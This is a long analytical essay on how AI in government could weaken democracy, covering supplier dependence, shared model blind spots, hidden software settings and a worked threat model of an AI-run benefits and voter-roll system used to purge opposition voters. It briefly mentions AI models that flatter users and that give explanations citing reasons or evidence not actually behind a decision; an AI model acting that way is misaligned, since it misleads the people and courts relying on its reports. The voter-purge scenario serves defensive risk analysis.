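The corridor is useful because it shows how a remedy for one danger can increase the other. Restricting powerful AI to government agencies would make it harder for criminals to get, but would also give an incumbent an advantage over everyone else. The idea is weak as a forecast because nobody has measured how wide the corridor is or how close any country is to its edge, so almost any shift in power can be made to fit afterwards.

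### The companies that supply the AI

If a government relies on AI instead of officials, it also relies on whoever supplies the AI. The supplier can raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it. How much power this gives the supplier depends mostly on how easily the government can switch to another. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a supplier's power is modest while it has competitors.

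Switching away from an AI supplier gets harder once the people who used to do the work have left. An agency with 500 caseworkers and a new AI system can drop the system if the supplier makes unreasonable demands. If only 20 caseworkers are left five years later, the agency would need months or years to hire and train replacements. It could protect itself by keeping enough staff to run essential services and by making sure its records work with a second company's model.

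Bullock and colleagues add that many agencies may build on the same model, so one flaw could affect decisions across the government. Overseers who each watch a single agency might not see the pattern.

Voters also have no say in the values of a purchased model. Developers decide what it refuses to do, which sources it relies on and how it weighs competing interests. When asked about federal rules, models favored the arguments of government and industry. A model with this bias could give a legislator preparing for a vote a slanted picture of the debate, even if the developer had no political aim.

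The problem would be greater if AI represented voters directly. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could express their views or even vote for them. They think it might be reasonable to let a twin act for someone if it were right 99% of the time. But if all the mistakes favored the same side, a 1% error rate would move the margin between two options by two percentage points, enough to decide a close vote. Independent auditors would have to check which side the errors favor as well as how many there are.

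Companies can also use money to influence the people who regulate them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry's decades of spending to shape policy and public attitudes. AI companies have a financial reason to oppose some regulation. They don't all want the same rules, so they may spend against one another, which limits how much influence any one of them can buy. But a campaign paid for by rival AI companies could still leave out views that none of them holds.

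Official filings reveal only part of what AI companies spend on politics, which is separate from what campaigns spend on AI-made ads. Super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for election ads, have to name their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Many politically active nonprofits don't have to name theirs, and when one of them gives to a super PAC, the filing may show only the nonprofit's name.

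### Why the link might hold

People have the vote for reasons beyond their economic usefulness. Retired people mostly don't work, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote in large numbers. Constitutions, courts and a widespread belief in equal rights also protect people who contribute little to the economy. This is probably the best reason to expect established democracies to hold up better than the oil states did. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire too, and no democracy has yet had to protect a population in which hardly anyone works.

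The change may also be slow enough for institutions to adapt. Labor's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, so the American government still depends heavily on its people's work. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a machine-learning model to find fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

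Good employment figures would not disprove the theory, though. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first because AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. Wages alone would therefore give little warning. The share of government revenue that comes from people's work would more directly measure how much the state needs them.

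Open models, which anyone can download and run, would weaken the suppliers' power. A government could run one on its own computers, and its critics could use the same model to examine its budget. Open models would help less where power depends on physical resources such as data centers or weapons. Bullock and colleagues also warn that spreading powerful AI too quickly could push a country toward the absent Leviathan.

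Taxes on capital could support people whose work is no longer needed, as Norway's oil income helps pay for its welfare state. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would leave citizens dependent on the government, but how dependent they became would vary with who received the money first. If AI profits go to the treasury, an incumbent can threaten to cut payments to opponents. If citizens own shares in AI companies and the government taxes their dividends, it still has to raise money from them. Their ownership would need strong legal protection, because a government that no longer needed their labor might be tempted to take the shares.

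## Where the frameworks fit AI systems poorly

Political scientists developed their accounts of democratic backsliding by studying governments that were staffed by people and mostly changed their laws in public. At least six assumptions behind those accounts hold less well once AI systems do much of the work of government, though some are fairly easy to revise.

### Decline without an author

The formal models of backsliding all start from people pursuing goals, but AI can also cause losses that nobody intended. For example, public debate can narrow when many people rely on a few similar language models, whose developers were only trying to make them safe and helpful. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite one study that found less variety of ideas in models' writing than in people's, and an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's own views toward the model's.

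Formal models can handle some of these cases if the people in them pursue ordinary goals and the harm is a side effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest treating public comment as a congestion game, in which people compete for a limited resource, here officials' attention.

Suppose an agency's staff have time to read 1,000 comments, and 100 groups send 10 each, so staff read them all. Then one group uses AI to send 50. The total is now 1,040, and if staff read 1,000 at random, they read about 48 from that group. The other groups have the same incentive. If they all send 50, staff receive 5,000 comments and again read about 10 from each group, but a comment containing an important fact now has only a one-in-five chance of being read.

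This works because each group knows it is competing for attention. It works less well for the narrowing of debate, since someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter isn't making a strategic choice about the variety of public opinion.

### Changes that leave no public record

When Turkey changed how it appointed the council that oversees judges, it passed a law that anyone could read. Researchers who code dated events and experts who score countries depend heavily on public acts like this one.

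A government can make a comparable change in software without announcing it. Suppose a benefits agency's system refers a claim to fraud investigators when it estimates the risk of fraud at above 90%. One official with access to the settings could lower the threshold to 70%, increasing investigations from 10,000 to 40,000 a year. Changing a statute to the same effect would require a vote.

The change may come from a supplier rather than the government. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to agree with users. Millions of people were using the model and could complain. But if a supplier's update made an agency's system slightly harsher toward claimants, the few dozen caseworkers using it might not notice.

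Publishing the code would not solve this, because the threshold may be stored separately. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) also points out that opacity can be institutional or strategic as well as technical. An official may prefer to keep the information secret.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose two repairs. One is to log every decision in a standard form that auditors can search across cases. If the log also included settings, an auditor could find the day the threshold changed. The other is a set of "Institutional Safety Levels", under which a new use of AI automatically brings new duties. For example, a court that went from having AI draft internal memos to having it recommend bail would have to tell the people affected, keep the system's full reasoning, require human approval, and allow appeals.

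These repairs would turn a hidden change into a public event that researchers could record and opponents could challenge. But someone has to define which changes count, or an official could classify the new fraud threshold as routine maintenance.

### Companies as political actors

In most accounts of backsliding, the main actor is an elected leader who uses the powers of the state. With AI, private software can become part of the state with little input from its leaders. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes EagleAI, a tool that activists used to challenge voter registrations, often on unreliable evidence. At least one Georgia county had approved it for maintaining its voter roll. The same software could therefore help activists file a challenge and the county decide it.

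The problem is larger for countries that can't train advanced models themselves. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify chip supply, access to cloud computing, and the models themselves as points where outsiders can gain power over these countries. They compare this to SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments, from which a country can be excluded. A government that loses access to chips knows that someone is putting pressure on it, but it may not notice that a model it buys reflects the developer's values, especially if its staff lack the skills to change the model's default behavior.

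George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, add that AI development is largely private in the United States but led by the state in China. An account centered on the state would therefore miss more of the relevant decisions in the United States than in China.

Adding companies to the formal model is fairly easy. Grillo and colleagues already count media outlets among the bodies that can constrain an executive, so a restrainer doesn't have to be part of the government. The model could treat a supplier that refuses a contract term, as Anthropic did, as a restrainer, and one that helps an incumbent as another player with its own goals.

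Companies are harder to hold accountable than elected officials, because voters can't remove a developer from office. In experiments that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite, representative samples of the public drafted rules for models. The resulting models did about as well on safety tests as models with developer-written rules, and showed less bias. The public could gain some influence over a model's values this way, but only if the company agreed to use the rules or a law required it to.

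### Checks that fail together

A court, an auditor and a newspaper may each catch abuses that the others miss, but this benefit shrinks if they all rely on the same language model.

Suppose each of the three misses a certain kind of abuse 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose they all use one model to search documents, and a blind spot in that model accounts for half of each institution's misses. The blind spot causes all of them to fail together 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, each fails separately about 11% of the time:

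0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³ ≈ 10.1%

Each institution still misses 20% of abuses, so evaluating any one of them would show no decline. But abuses now get past all three more than twelve times as often, and adding more institutions barely helps.

| Number of institutions checking | Independent failures | Same model (10% shared blind spot) | Different but similar models (3% shared blind spot) |
|---|---|---|---|
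| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 3.0% |

The numbers are invented, and there is little evidence on how many institutions in one country use the same model for the same work. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues note in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI already selects the news people read and increasingly informs courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems. That makes shared dependence plausible, but it doesn't show that a judge and a reporter are using the same model to examine the same contract. Institutions also shared sources before AI. Many newspapers print the same news agency's stories, and lawyers search the same few databases.

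Of the six assumptions, this one would probably benefit most from a practical fix. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want governments to buy from several suppliers and require common standards, so that an agency can change models without rebuilding its systems. They also suggest running different models on the same material and examining where they disagree. This would help but not fully solve the problem, because companies train their models in similar ways and may give them similar blind spots (see the last column of the table).

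Government purchasing rules also don't apply to newspapers. A newspaper or an auditor could protect itself by having people review a small random sample of documents without AI. The reviewers would miss many individual abuses, but they might find a kind of abuse that the model never flags.

### Scores that come once a year

George and Klaus published their paper on 8 January 2026 and had to rely on V-Dem's scores for 2024. They reported that the average person worldwide lived under a level of democracy last seen in 1985. The 2025 scores moved that year back to 1978. Parts of the steep American decline of 2025 were over a year old when they appeared in the index.

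A delay like this matters more when a supplier can update the model in every agency overnight than when a leader needs a decade to weaken the courts. Experts also can't score a change they haven't heard about, and a questionnaire about whether the legislature investigates the executive won't include a question about which model the tax office uses.

The solution is to keep the index for comparing countries and add faster measures of particular systems. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend retesting AI systems while they are in use and having organizations share reports of incidents and near misses. Each month, an agency could also publish the share of its automated decisions that people overturn on appeal.

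Monthly figures are noisier than yearly ones. Appeals might rise because a charity started helping people file them, or fall because claimants had given up. A sudden change is therefore a reason to inspect the system, but it doesn't prove that the system has become less fair. Expert judgment is still better for questions that no one can answer with an automated count, such as whether judges are afraid of the government.

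### Too few past cases

Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar past cases. Base rates for ordinary backsliding are already disputed. Grillo and colleagues call it an open question whether democracies now backslide more often than autocracies democratize.

No comparable record exists for democracies that have handed most of their government work to AI, and it would take many cases to build one. Suppose ten democracies did this and none broke down over the next decade. That would be encouraging, but if each had actually faced a 26% risk, all ten would still have survived about 5% of the time:

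0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Ten successes could not rule out a fairly high risk. In practice they would be even weaker evidence, because the countries that automated first would probably differ from the rest.

Researchers therefore reason from older technologies, and that record gives some grounds for skepticism. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that fears about "filter bubbles" on social media were overstated. Algorithms had very small effects compared with other influences, and people were less politically segregated online than in person. They argue that chatbots are different because they answer objections, adapt to the user and increasingly remember past conversations. These differences are real, but the earlier mistake is a good reason to ask for measurements before accepting a similar prediction.

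An average across countries could also mislead. Mentxaka and colleagues cite comparative research suggesting that how AI development relates to the quality of democracy depends on political and institutional conditions. A base rate from countries with strong courts would then be a poor guide to countries without them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose partly making up for the missing history with simulations in which language models play citizens and officials. Researchers could increase the number of AI-written comments until officials can no longer find the useful ones, or test whether opinions become less varied when most simulated citizens use the same model. But simulated people inherit the biases of the models that play them, so researchers have to check their behavior against that of real people.

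A simulation can probably estimate fairly well when a comment office will fall behind, since that depends mostly on how fast comments arrive and how long they take to read. It is much less reliable for predicting whether a frightened judge will defy a president. This makes base rates the hardest of the six assumptions to fix. Forecasters can still use historical rates for the familiar steps in a threat, such as how often aspiring autocrats lose elections, and state that their figures for the new steps are guesses.

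### Governance as a loop

The main alternative to these accounts starts from a process instead of a leader. The political scientist David Easton presented it cautiously in *An Approach to the Analysis of Political Systems* (1957) as "a mere orientation to the problem of theory". He later defined a political system as the activities through which a society distributes what people value, in decisions they feel bound to accept. In a critique of his work, *General Theory in Political Science* (1972) gives wealth and the observance of a religious norm as examples of what people might value.

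Easton wanted to avoid the word "state" because he found it hopelessly ambiguous. In *The Political System Besieged by the State* (1981), he counted at least 140 definitions of it. The political scientist Karl Deutsch compared communication in government to the nerves of a body. According to Politika Perú's *The nerves of government*, a description of Deutsch's book of that name, he treated government less as a problem of power than of steering, which depends on communication.

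Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues divide the process into three stages. In a town with unreliable buses, it might go like this:

1. **Input.** Residents complain to the council, sign petitions and vote.
2. **Processing.** The council weighs the complaints against its budget and changes two routes.
3. **Feedback.** It publishes the decision and its reasons. Residents see whether the buses improve, and use what they learn when they next complain or vote.

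Information has to get from each stage of the process to the next. If nobody reads the complaints, or residents can't make sense of the council's reasons, the process stops working even though everyone is still doing their work. This description doesn't require a malicious actor, a new law or even a state, so it can include cases that accounts of democratic backsliding leave out.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues place seven threats on this loop and ask how each relates to alignment, the effort to make AI models behave as people intend.

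| Threat | What goes wrong | Where it does most damage | Would better-aligned models help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | People take their arguments from a few similar models | Public debate | Partly, but current alignment methods contribute to it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants agree with people and harden their views | Public debate | Partly, but current alignment methods contribute to it |
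| Congested bureaucracy | Submissions exceed what staff can read | Processing | No |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than anyone can check it | Processing | Slightly, by refusing the most obvious fakes |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct or contest a decision | Accountability | Partly, if models' explanations become more reliable |
| Normative centralization | Developers' values enter government along with their models | Authority over values | Not on its own, because the model is behaving as designed |
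| Power concentration | Governments need citizens less and AI suppliers more | Every stage | No |

The last column shows which problems AI companies could reduce by training their models differently. For example, they could make an assistant less eager to agree with people. But even a perfectly honest, law-abiding model would make it easy to send an agency more letters than it can read.

### A different way to sort the threats

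Summerfield and colleagues sort AI's effects by the part of democracy they affect. Epistemic effects concern citizens' ability to make informed choices. Material effects concern the mechanisms of democracy, such as elections and public administration. Foundational effects concern its principles, including equality and the accountability of officials.

They pair the dangers in each group with possible benefits more systematically than the list of seven threats does. Under epistemic effects, for example, they worry about AI-made propaganda but also describe an experiment in which a language model suggested more polite wording to Americans arguing about gun control. People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and those conversations went better. Under material effects, they cite a study in which more than half of chatbots' answers to practical questions about US voting were inaccurate,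 but they also expect AI to help citizens understand their rights.

The two schemes classify the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire differently. Summerfield and colleagues discuss them under material effects because the calls interfered with voting, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues discuss them under epistemic flood because of the verification gap. Both classifications are reasonable, but the first points toward protecting voters' access to the ballot and the second toward faster corrections.

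For a threat model, the loop is usually more helpful because analysts can use it to identify which step fails and what should have happened next. The scheme by Summerfield and colleagues is better for deciding whether a use of AI is worth its risks. Mentxaka and colleagues offer a third scheme, which lists risks and benefits separately and allows one case to belong to several categories. They say that nobody has yet validated it empirically. The same caution applies to all three schemes, because fitting a threat into a scheme is not evidence that the threat is large.

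### What the loop leaves out

Easton criticized the Marxist theorist Nicos Poulantzas for a theory that gave people's conscious choices no role and left little room for error or accident. Easton's own approach has a milder form of the same weakness. *General Theory in Political Science* describes his political system as consisting of interactions, not of persons or even roles. This makes it easy to lose sight of who wanted an outcome.

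In the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*, the political scientist Margaret Levi illustrates the problem with the Colorado River. In the 19th century, the US government gave settlers in the Southwest plots of a size suited to the wetter, more fertile Midwest. Most of the settlers failed, and wealthier farmers took over their land. A 1922 agreement formalized the competition for water among the states. Powerful farmers and cities then won expensive dams, while the authorities ignored Mexico, weaker states, small farmers and indigenous peoples. The authorities also kept ignoring the scientific evidence as it improved.

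The authorities served interests that benefited from ignoring the warnings, so better communication would not have saved the river. Similarly, Australian officials kept Robodebt going despite legal warnings and public complaints. A loop diagram would correctly show a failure of feedback in both cases, but it wouldn't explain much.

The loop diagram also looks the same whether an official is overwhelmed or acting in bad faith. Suppose an agency receives a million AI-written comments and closes its comment system. Its staff may be exhausted, or its head may have been looking for an excuse to stop listening to the public. More staff and better software would help in the first case, but the second calls for a court order or a new head.

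People also respond to safeguards. If the agency installs a filter, a determined sender will test it and write comments that get through. Someone who thinks only about the agency's capacity will keep preparing for the kind of flood that has already happened, even as senders change their methods. The formal models of backsliding handle this better because they include each side's response to the other.

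It can also be hard to establish who is responsible when an AI system fails. Summerfield and colleagues mention an airline whose chatbot gave a customer wrong advice. The airline tried to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A minister could similarly blame "the system" for a failure. A threat model should therefore name, for each stage of the loop, who chose the software, who can change it and who benefits if it fails.

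These criticisms apply more to the diagram than to how Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use it, since their seventh threat is entirely about power.

### The case for looking at politics first

Someone could accept all these repairs and still think the subject gets too much attention. George and Klaus report that some scholars think familiar problems, such as keeping eligible people from voting, remain the greatest threats to democracy. They also report the view that AI's effects on elections have so far been "overblown". On this view, work on deepfakes takes time away from work on courts, legislatures and voting rights.

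The record up to 2026 mostly supports this, since neither Turkey's long decline nor the weak congressional oversight of 2025 depended on AI. Public worry is an unreliable guide to the danger. In a Carnegie survey in summer 2025, 57% of Californians said they were very concerned about deepfakes and other AI-made content influencing elections, but the strategists NPR interviewed about the 2026 midterms saw little effect from AI-made ads.

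George and Klaus mention Romania as a more serious case. A court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after a Russian operation that reportedly used AI and other digital tools. The case shows that online interference can have major consequences, but not how much AI contributed to them.

A more optimistic argument is that institutions will adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Taiwan provides some support for this. In 2024 it brought 447 randomly chosen citizens together online to discuss deepfake ads that impersonated public figures. They wanted platforms to be liable for such ads, and a law passed with support from several parties. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year.

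That result is impressive, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the law caused the whole drop. Impersonation ads are also an easy target because no governing party depends on them. An incumbent who benefits from secret software settings has a strong reason to block a law that would reveal them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that institutions may have only years to adapt, where they once had decades, and that AI could weaken the same institutions that need to adapt.

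The argument for putting politics first explains past decline well, but it is a weaker reason to ignore AI in the future. It is most convincing about spending. A country that can afford only one of a deepfake detector and an independent inspector general should usually choose the inspector, who can investigate officials whether or not they used AI. But the inspector will need the legal power to demand software logs as well as emails, which is much easier to enact before an agency has something to hide.

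## A worked threat model, from institution to warning signs

In this invented example, the elected president of a republic with 4 million voters signs a contract with one AI company two years before the next election. The company's system will decide claims for unemployment and sickness benefits. It will also compare the voter roll with the benefit agency's records to find people who have died, moved away or never had the right to vote. The contract may be sensible, because claims take months and the roll is badly out of date.

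### The institution and what it does

The voter roll has to let each eligible citizen vote once, and the benefit agency has to pay people under published rules regardless of their politics. Both matter for vertical accountability, because a citizen who is missing from the roll can't vote against the president, and one who fears for her income may not campaign against him. Until now the two institutions had separate staff and files, but under the contract they share a supplier, a model and a database.

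Security engineers call the points where an attacker could reach a system its attack surface. *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (Farrell and Schneier, 2018) applies this idea to democracy as a whole, treating it as an information system that depends partly on knowledge its citizens share.

Their shorter account, *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), distinguishes common political knowledge, such as how elections work, from contested political knowledge, such as how high taxes should be. A democracy needs broad agreement on the first and benefits from argument about the second. An autocracy needs agreement on who rules, but it is safer when nobody knows how many others oppose the regime. Before the Arab Spring, Tunisia's government kept its citizens unsure in this way, until Facebook made it easier to learn how many others detested it. Farrell and Schneier use this difference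 to explain why the same disinformation can stabilize Russia and destabilize the United States.

*Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Information Attacks* describes two kinds of attack. Flooding confuses citizens about what other citizens believe. A confidence attack makes people doubt the procedures, such as elections and the census, that turn millions of individual answers into a public result. The paper argues that democracies can survive flooding more easily. It doesn't measure either kind of attack, but its argument implies that the republic must also protect the shared belief that the voter roll is honest, which a president can damage without removing any voters.

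### Actors and motives

The president wants to be reelected, his ministers want savings, and the supplier wants to keep its contract. Farrell and Schneier argue that defenders should take attacks by insiders as seriously as attacks by foreigners. In *Democracy's Dilemma*, they expect domestic actors to cause bigger and more immediate problems than foreign actors.

The opposition belongs on the list too. In Alabama's 2017 Senate race, groups supporting the Democrat, Doug Jones, created a fake Facebook page to divide Republicans and suggested that Russian bots were supporting his opponent. They acted partly because they believed Russia had used similar tactics to help Donald Trump. They wanted to win the seat, and the damage to trust in elections was a by-product. In the republic, the opposition might claim that the system had removed 200,000 of its voters when it could document only 2,000.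 If it then won, the president's supporters would have a reason to reject the result.

### What the system can already do

Existing AI is capable enough for this threat. A language model can read a claim, compare it with other records and write a letter explaining the decision. The reasons in the letter may not be the real ones, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that the letter may even cite evidence that isn't in the file.

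We would learn little about the danger from the model's test scores. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capability is only a source of risk, and the harm also depends on who uses it, against whom and by what route. In the republic, it matters more that the system passes information between its two tasks. If a claimant doesn't answer a letter, the system records that she may have moved, then uses that record as a reason to flag her on the voter roll.

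### The steps and who could stop them

1. **The president tries to gain an advantage.** An aide asks the supplier for stricter checks in districts with "high error rates", which happen to be opposition districts. More people there get letters and miss the deadline, so they lose both their benefits and their registrations.
2. **The staff can't stop him.** Caseworkers and election officials object, but managers overrule them or give them too little time to read the files.
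3. **The courts act too late.** People sue, but no judge restores their registrations before the election.
4. **The voters can't reverse it.** The president stays in office because of the removals or because of a dispute over the roll.

Leaders who want to tilt an election often start long before polling day, although nobody can yet estimate how often they would use an AI supplier to do it. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can continue with a policy despite legal warnings from its own officials, but American election offices refused federal requests to set certain ballots aside in 2026.

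Courts have a mixed record. Robodebt ran for more than four years before a court ruling ended it, and the republic has only two years. An American judge blocked the expanded SAVE voter checks the year after they began, but the Supreme Court revived them weeks before the midterms. The evidence about voters mostly counts against the threat model, because aspiring autocrats most often lose power by losing an election.

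| Step | Who could stop it | Evidence that it can happen | Warning sign | Safeguard, and who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president tries | Supplier; legislators in his own party | Fair for early manipulation, none for this method | Settings change without a public reason | Legislature requires public notice of every change |
| Staff can't stop him | Caseworkers, agency lawyers, election officials | Good, but mainly from one scheme | Staff approve cases faster than they could read them | Auditor tests reviewers; legislature protects staff who refuse |
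| Courts act too late | Judges, ombudsman, legal-aid lawyers | Mixed | Agency pays off people who sue, so no court rules on the system | Auditor keeps a copy of the logs; legislature sets short deadlines for hearings |
| Voters can't reverse it | Voters, election commission, observers | Mostly against | Removals rise in the last months, mainly in opposition districts | Commission keeps the old roll, offers provisional ballots and audits paper ballots |

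The warning sign for staff is approving cases faster than they can read them, which is easy to measure. A reviewer who approves 400 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, she can't be checking each one properly. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests random audits to catch approvals this fast.

A warning sign is most useful if the law sets the response in advance. For example, the election commission might have to suspend removals in any district where they exceed twice the national rate, until an auditor has checked a sample. A high rate may have an innocent cause, such as a large student population that moves every summer.

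*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* also argues that governments may need to build their own AI for core functions so that they don't depend on a vendor. That would help if the vendor were the main danger, but in this case it would remove one of the few outsiders able to refuse the president's request.

### Working out the probability

Suppose analysts put the chance of an attempt at 0.5, the chance that staff can't stop it at 0.6, the chance that courts act too late at 0.4, and the chance that voters can't reverse it at 0.5. Then:

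0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%

The calculation is correct only if each number is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. The analysts may have based the 0.4 on ordinary lawsuits, in which claimants could get their files and question the caseworker. Once the president has bypassed the staff, the system may hold the only record of why it stopped a claim, and the explanation it produces for the judge may be false. Journalists and voters would have to rely on the same system to find out how many people it had removed.

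If control of the evidence means that courts and voters always fail once the staff have failed, their two probabilities become 1:

0.5 × 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.30, or 30%

The next table shows where the attempt ends in each case.

| Outcome | Separate evidence | One system controls the evidence | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| Staff stop it | 20% | 20% | Little |
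| Courts stop it in time | 18% | 0% | Some people's benefits, for months |
| Voters reverse it | 6% | 0% | Benefits, and some eligible people's votes |
| Nobody stops it | 6% | 30% | The ability to replace the president |

Even with separate evidence, the 6% understates the danger to individual voters. Whoever wins the election, eligible people lose their votes if the courts act too late, and the chance of that is 12%.

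The analysts may not know who would control the evidence. If they think there is a one-in-four chance the system would control all of it, the overall risk is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 6% = 12%. Finding out who keeps the records would therefore improve the estimate more than debating whether the chance of an attempt is 0.5 or 0.6.

The same calculation helps in choosing safeguards. If the system does control the evidence, halving the chance that the president gets past the staff would reduce the risk from 30% to 15%. Giving the auditor a separate, complete copy of the logs could bring the risk back to 6%, provided that courts and voters can use the copy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want such records to show which sources the system consulted and how uncertain it was.

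### Tracing steps from hazard to harm

Engineers can find these connections with event trees and fault trees. The table of outcomes is a simple event tree, which starts from one event and follows what might happen next. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to everything that could cause it. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the nuclear and aviation industries use the two together. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) also traces pathways in both directions.

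Working backward from the harm reveals a danger that the four steps could easily miss. Suppose the harm is that the winner of the election can't take office. Wrongful removals from the roll could cause this. So could a president who loses, says the system left thousands of ineligible people on the roll, and persuades the legislature to reject the result. This can work without anyone tampering with the roll if nobody can show how the system checked it. Farrell and Schneier would call this a confidence attack.

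Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building such scenarios and then estimating how likely and how harmful they are. They find that published estimates often overlook the links between events. A Bayesian network can represent these links by connecting each event to the events that affect its probability. In the republic, "the system controls the evidence" would have arrows to the courts and the voters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such a network to describe the risk of cyberattacks before AI. Nine security experts then helped estimate how much risk AI adds in one scenario.

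That work follows the six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The first three steps are to choose scenarios, break each into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. The last three are to choose indicators of what AI can do, estimate how those capabilities change each part, and combine the results.

Analysts can easily forget to estimate the risk without AI. If the republic had kept its caseworkers and paper files, the president might have had only a 0.2 chance of getting past the staff, making the total 2% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5). The new system adds 4 percentage points if the evidence stays separate and 28 if it doesn't. Without that comparison, analysts would attribute the whole risk to AI, even though part of it already existed.

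Single numbers also look more certain than they are. If each of the four probabilities could be 0.2 higher or lower, the 6% could be anywhere from 0.7% to about 24%. Murray and colleagues have experts give a range for each number, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks values from the ranges and calculates the result. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands of probability when there is little history to go on. For the republic, broad bands show the uncertainty better, because a simulation can't make up for guesses about how a president or a judge will behave.

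### The same case with no ill intent

Now suppose the president only wants shorter queues. One of the supplier's updates makes the model slightly more likely to treat an unanswered letter as a sign that someone has moved. People who rent, change address often or read the official language poorly start losing their benefits and then their registrations. Tired reviewers approve the decisions, and nobody has lied or broken a rule.

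*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the term "threat modelling" for such cases because the term implies that someone is making the threat. The paper instead maps a hazard, an event and a consequence. Here the hazard is a system that can stop benefits and flag voters, the event is the update, and the consequence is that eligible people can't vote.

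| Part of the model | Deliberate version | Version with no ill intent |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Voter roll, benefits, trust in both | Unchanged |
| Actor and motive | A president who wants an advantage | None; the process is an update, a backlog and missed letters |
| AI capability | Matching records, deciding claims, writing reasons | Unchanged |
| First step | An aide requests stricter checks | The supplier changes how the model treats unanswered letters |
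| Staff | Managers overrule them | They trust the system or run out of time |
| Courts | They act too late | Few people sue, because each loss looks like an isolated mistake |
| Voters | They can't remove the president | They don't know there is anything to reverse |
| Warning signs | Removals rise in opposition districts | Removals rise among people who move often, in every district |
| Safeguards | Penalties, protection for staff who refuse, separate logs | Tests before each update, separate logs, automatic restoration of wrongly removed voters |

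The chance of an attempt no longer applies, so the analysts need to know how often an update causes harm. If the supplier updates the model monthly and each update has a 3% chance of a harmful change, the chance of at least one harmful change in two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). That is about as high as the chance of a deliberate attempt, although the removals would probably favor one party less strongly.

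Describing a threat as a chain of steps also hides feedback between the steps. People who have lost their income may stop answering letters and appealing. The agency sees fewer appeals, concludes that the system is making fewer mistakes and cuts the staff who handle appeals, which makes the remaining mistakes harder to correct. Chin notes that in complex systems, small failures can combine into a large one even when every part seems to be working as intended. His example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms that traders had adopted over years reacted to one large sale, and American stock indices briefly lost almost $1 trillion within minutes.

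*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 documents, similarly finds that AI risks to whole societies rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for such diffuse risks. In the republic, it could still estimate how often an update wrongly removes voters, but it would be much less reliable for the slow loss of trust that follows.

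### Testing the model

**Past cases.** Analysts could apply the model using only what people knew when Robodebt began in 2015 and see whether it identifies the staff and the courts as weak points. They should then do the same for automated schemes that worked well, because testing only on scandals can't show how often the model raises false alarms. Such tests are still rare. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a score for the severity of AI incidents in democracies but leaves testing it against documented failures to future work.

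As an exercise, the auditor could secretly add 20 wrongly decided test claims to the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers missed all 20, they would probably be catching fewer than 15% of such errors, since reviewers who caught 15% would miss all 20 only about 4% of the time. In a second exercise, a court clerk could request the full records of 50 old decisions. If the records took four months to arrive, the analysts should raise the 0.4 estimate for courts acting too late.

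**Simulation.** As with public comments, a simulation can predict a queue better than it can predict a frightened judge's decision. Suppose the system wrongly removes 30,000 people, and 40 officials can each restore 10 a day. Restoring everyone would take 75 working days, or 15 weeks. The republic would therefore need to stop removals at least 15 weeks before the election, slightly earlier than the 90-day cutoff in American federal law.

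Publishing the results is also risky because, as Farrell and Schneier warn, exaggerated alarm can damage confidence in the institution it is meant to protect. They recommend pairing warnings with practical remedies that the public can see and understand. If the exercise finds that the voter roll is easy to corrupt, the election commission should explain how voters can check their registration and what it is doing to fix the problem.

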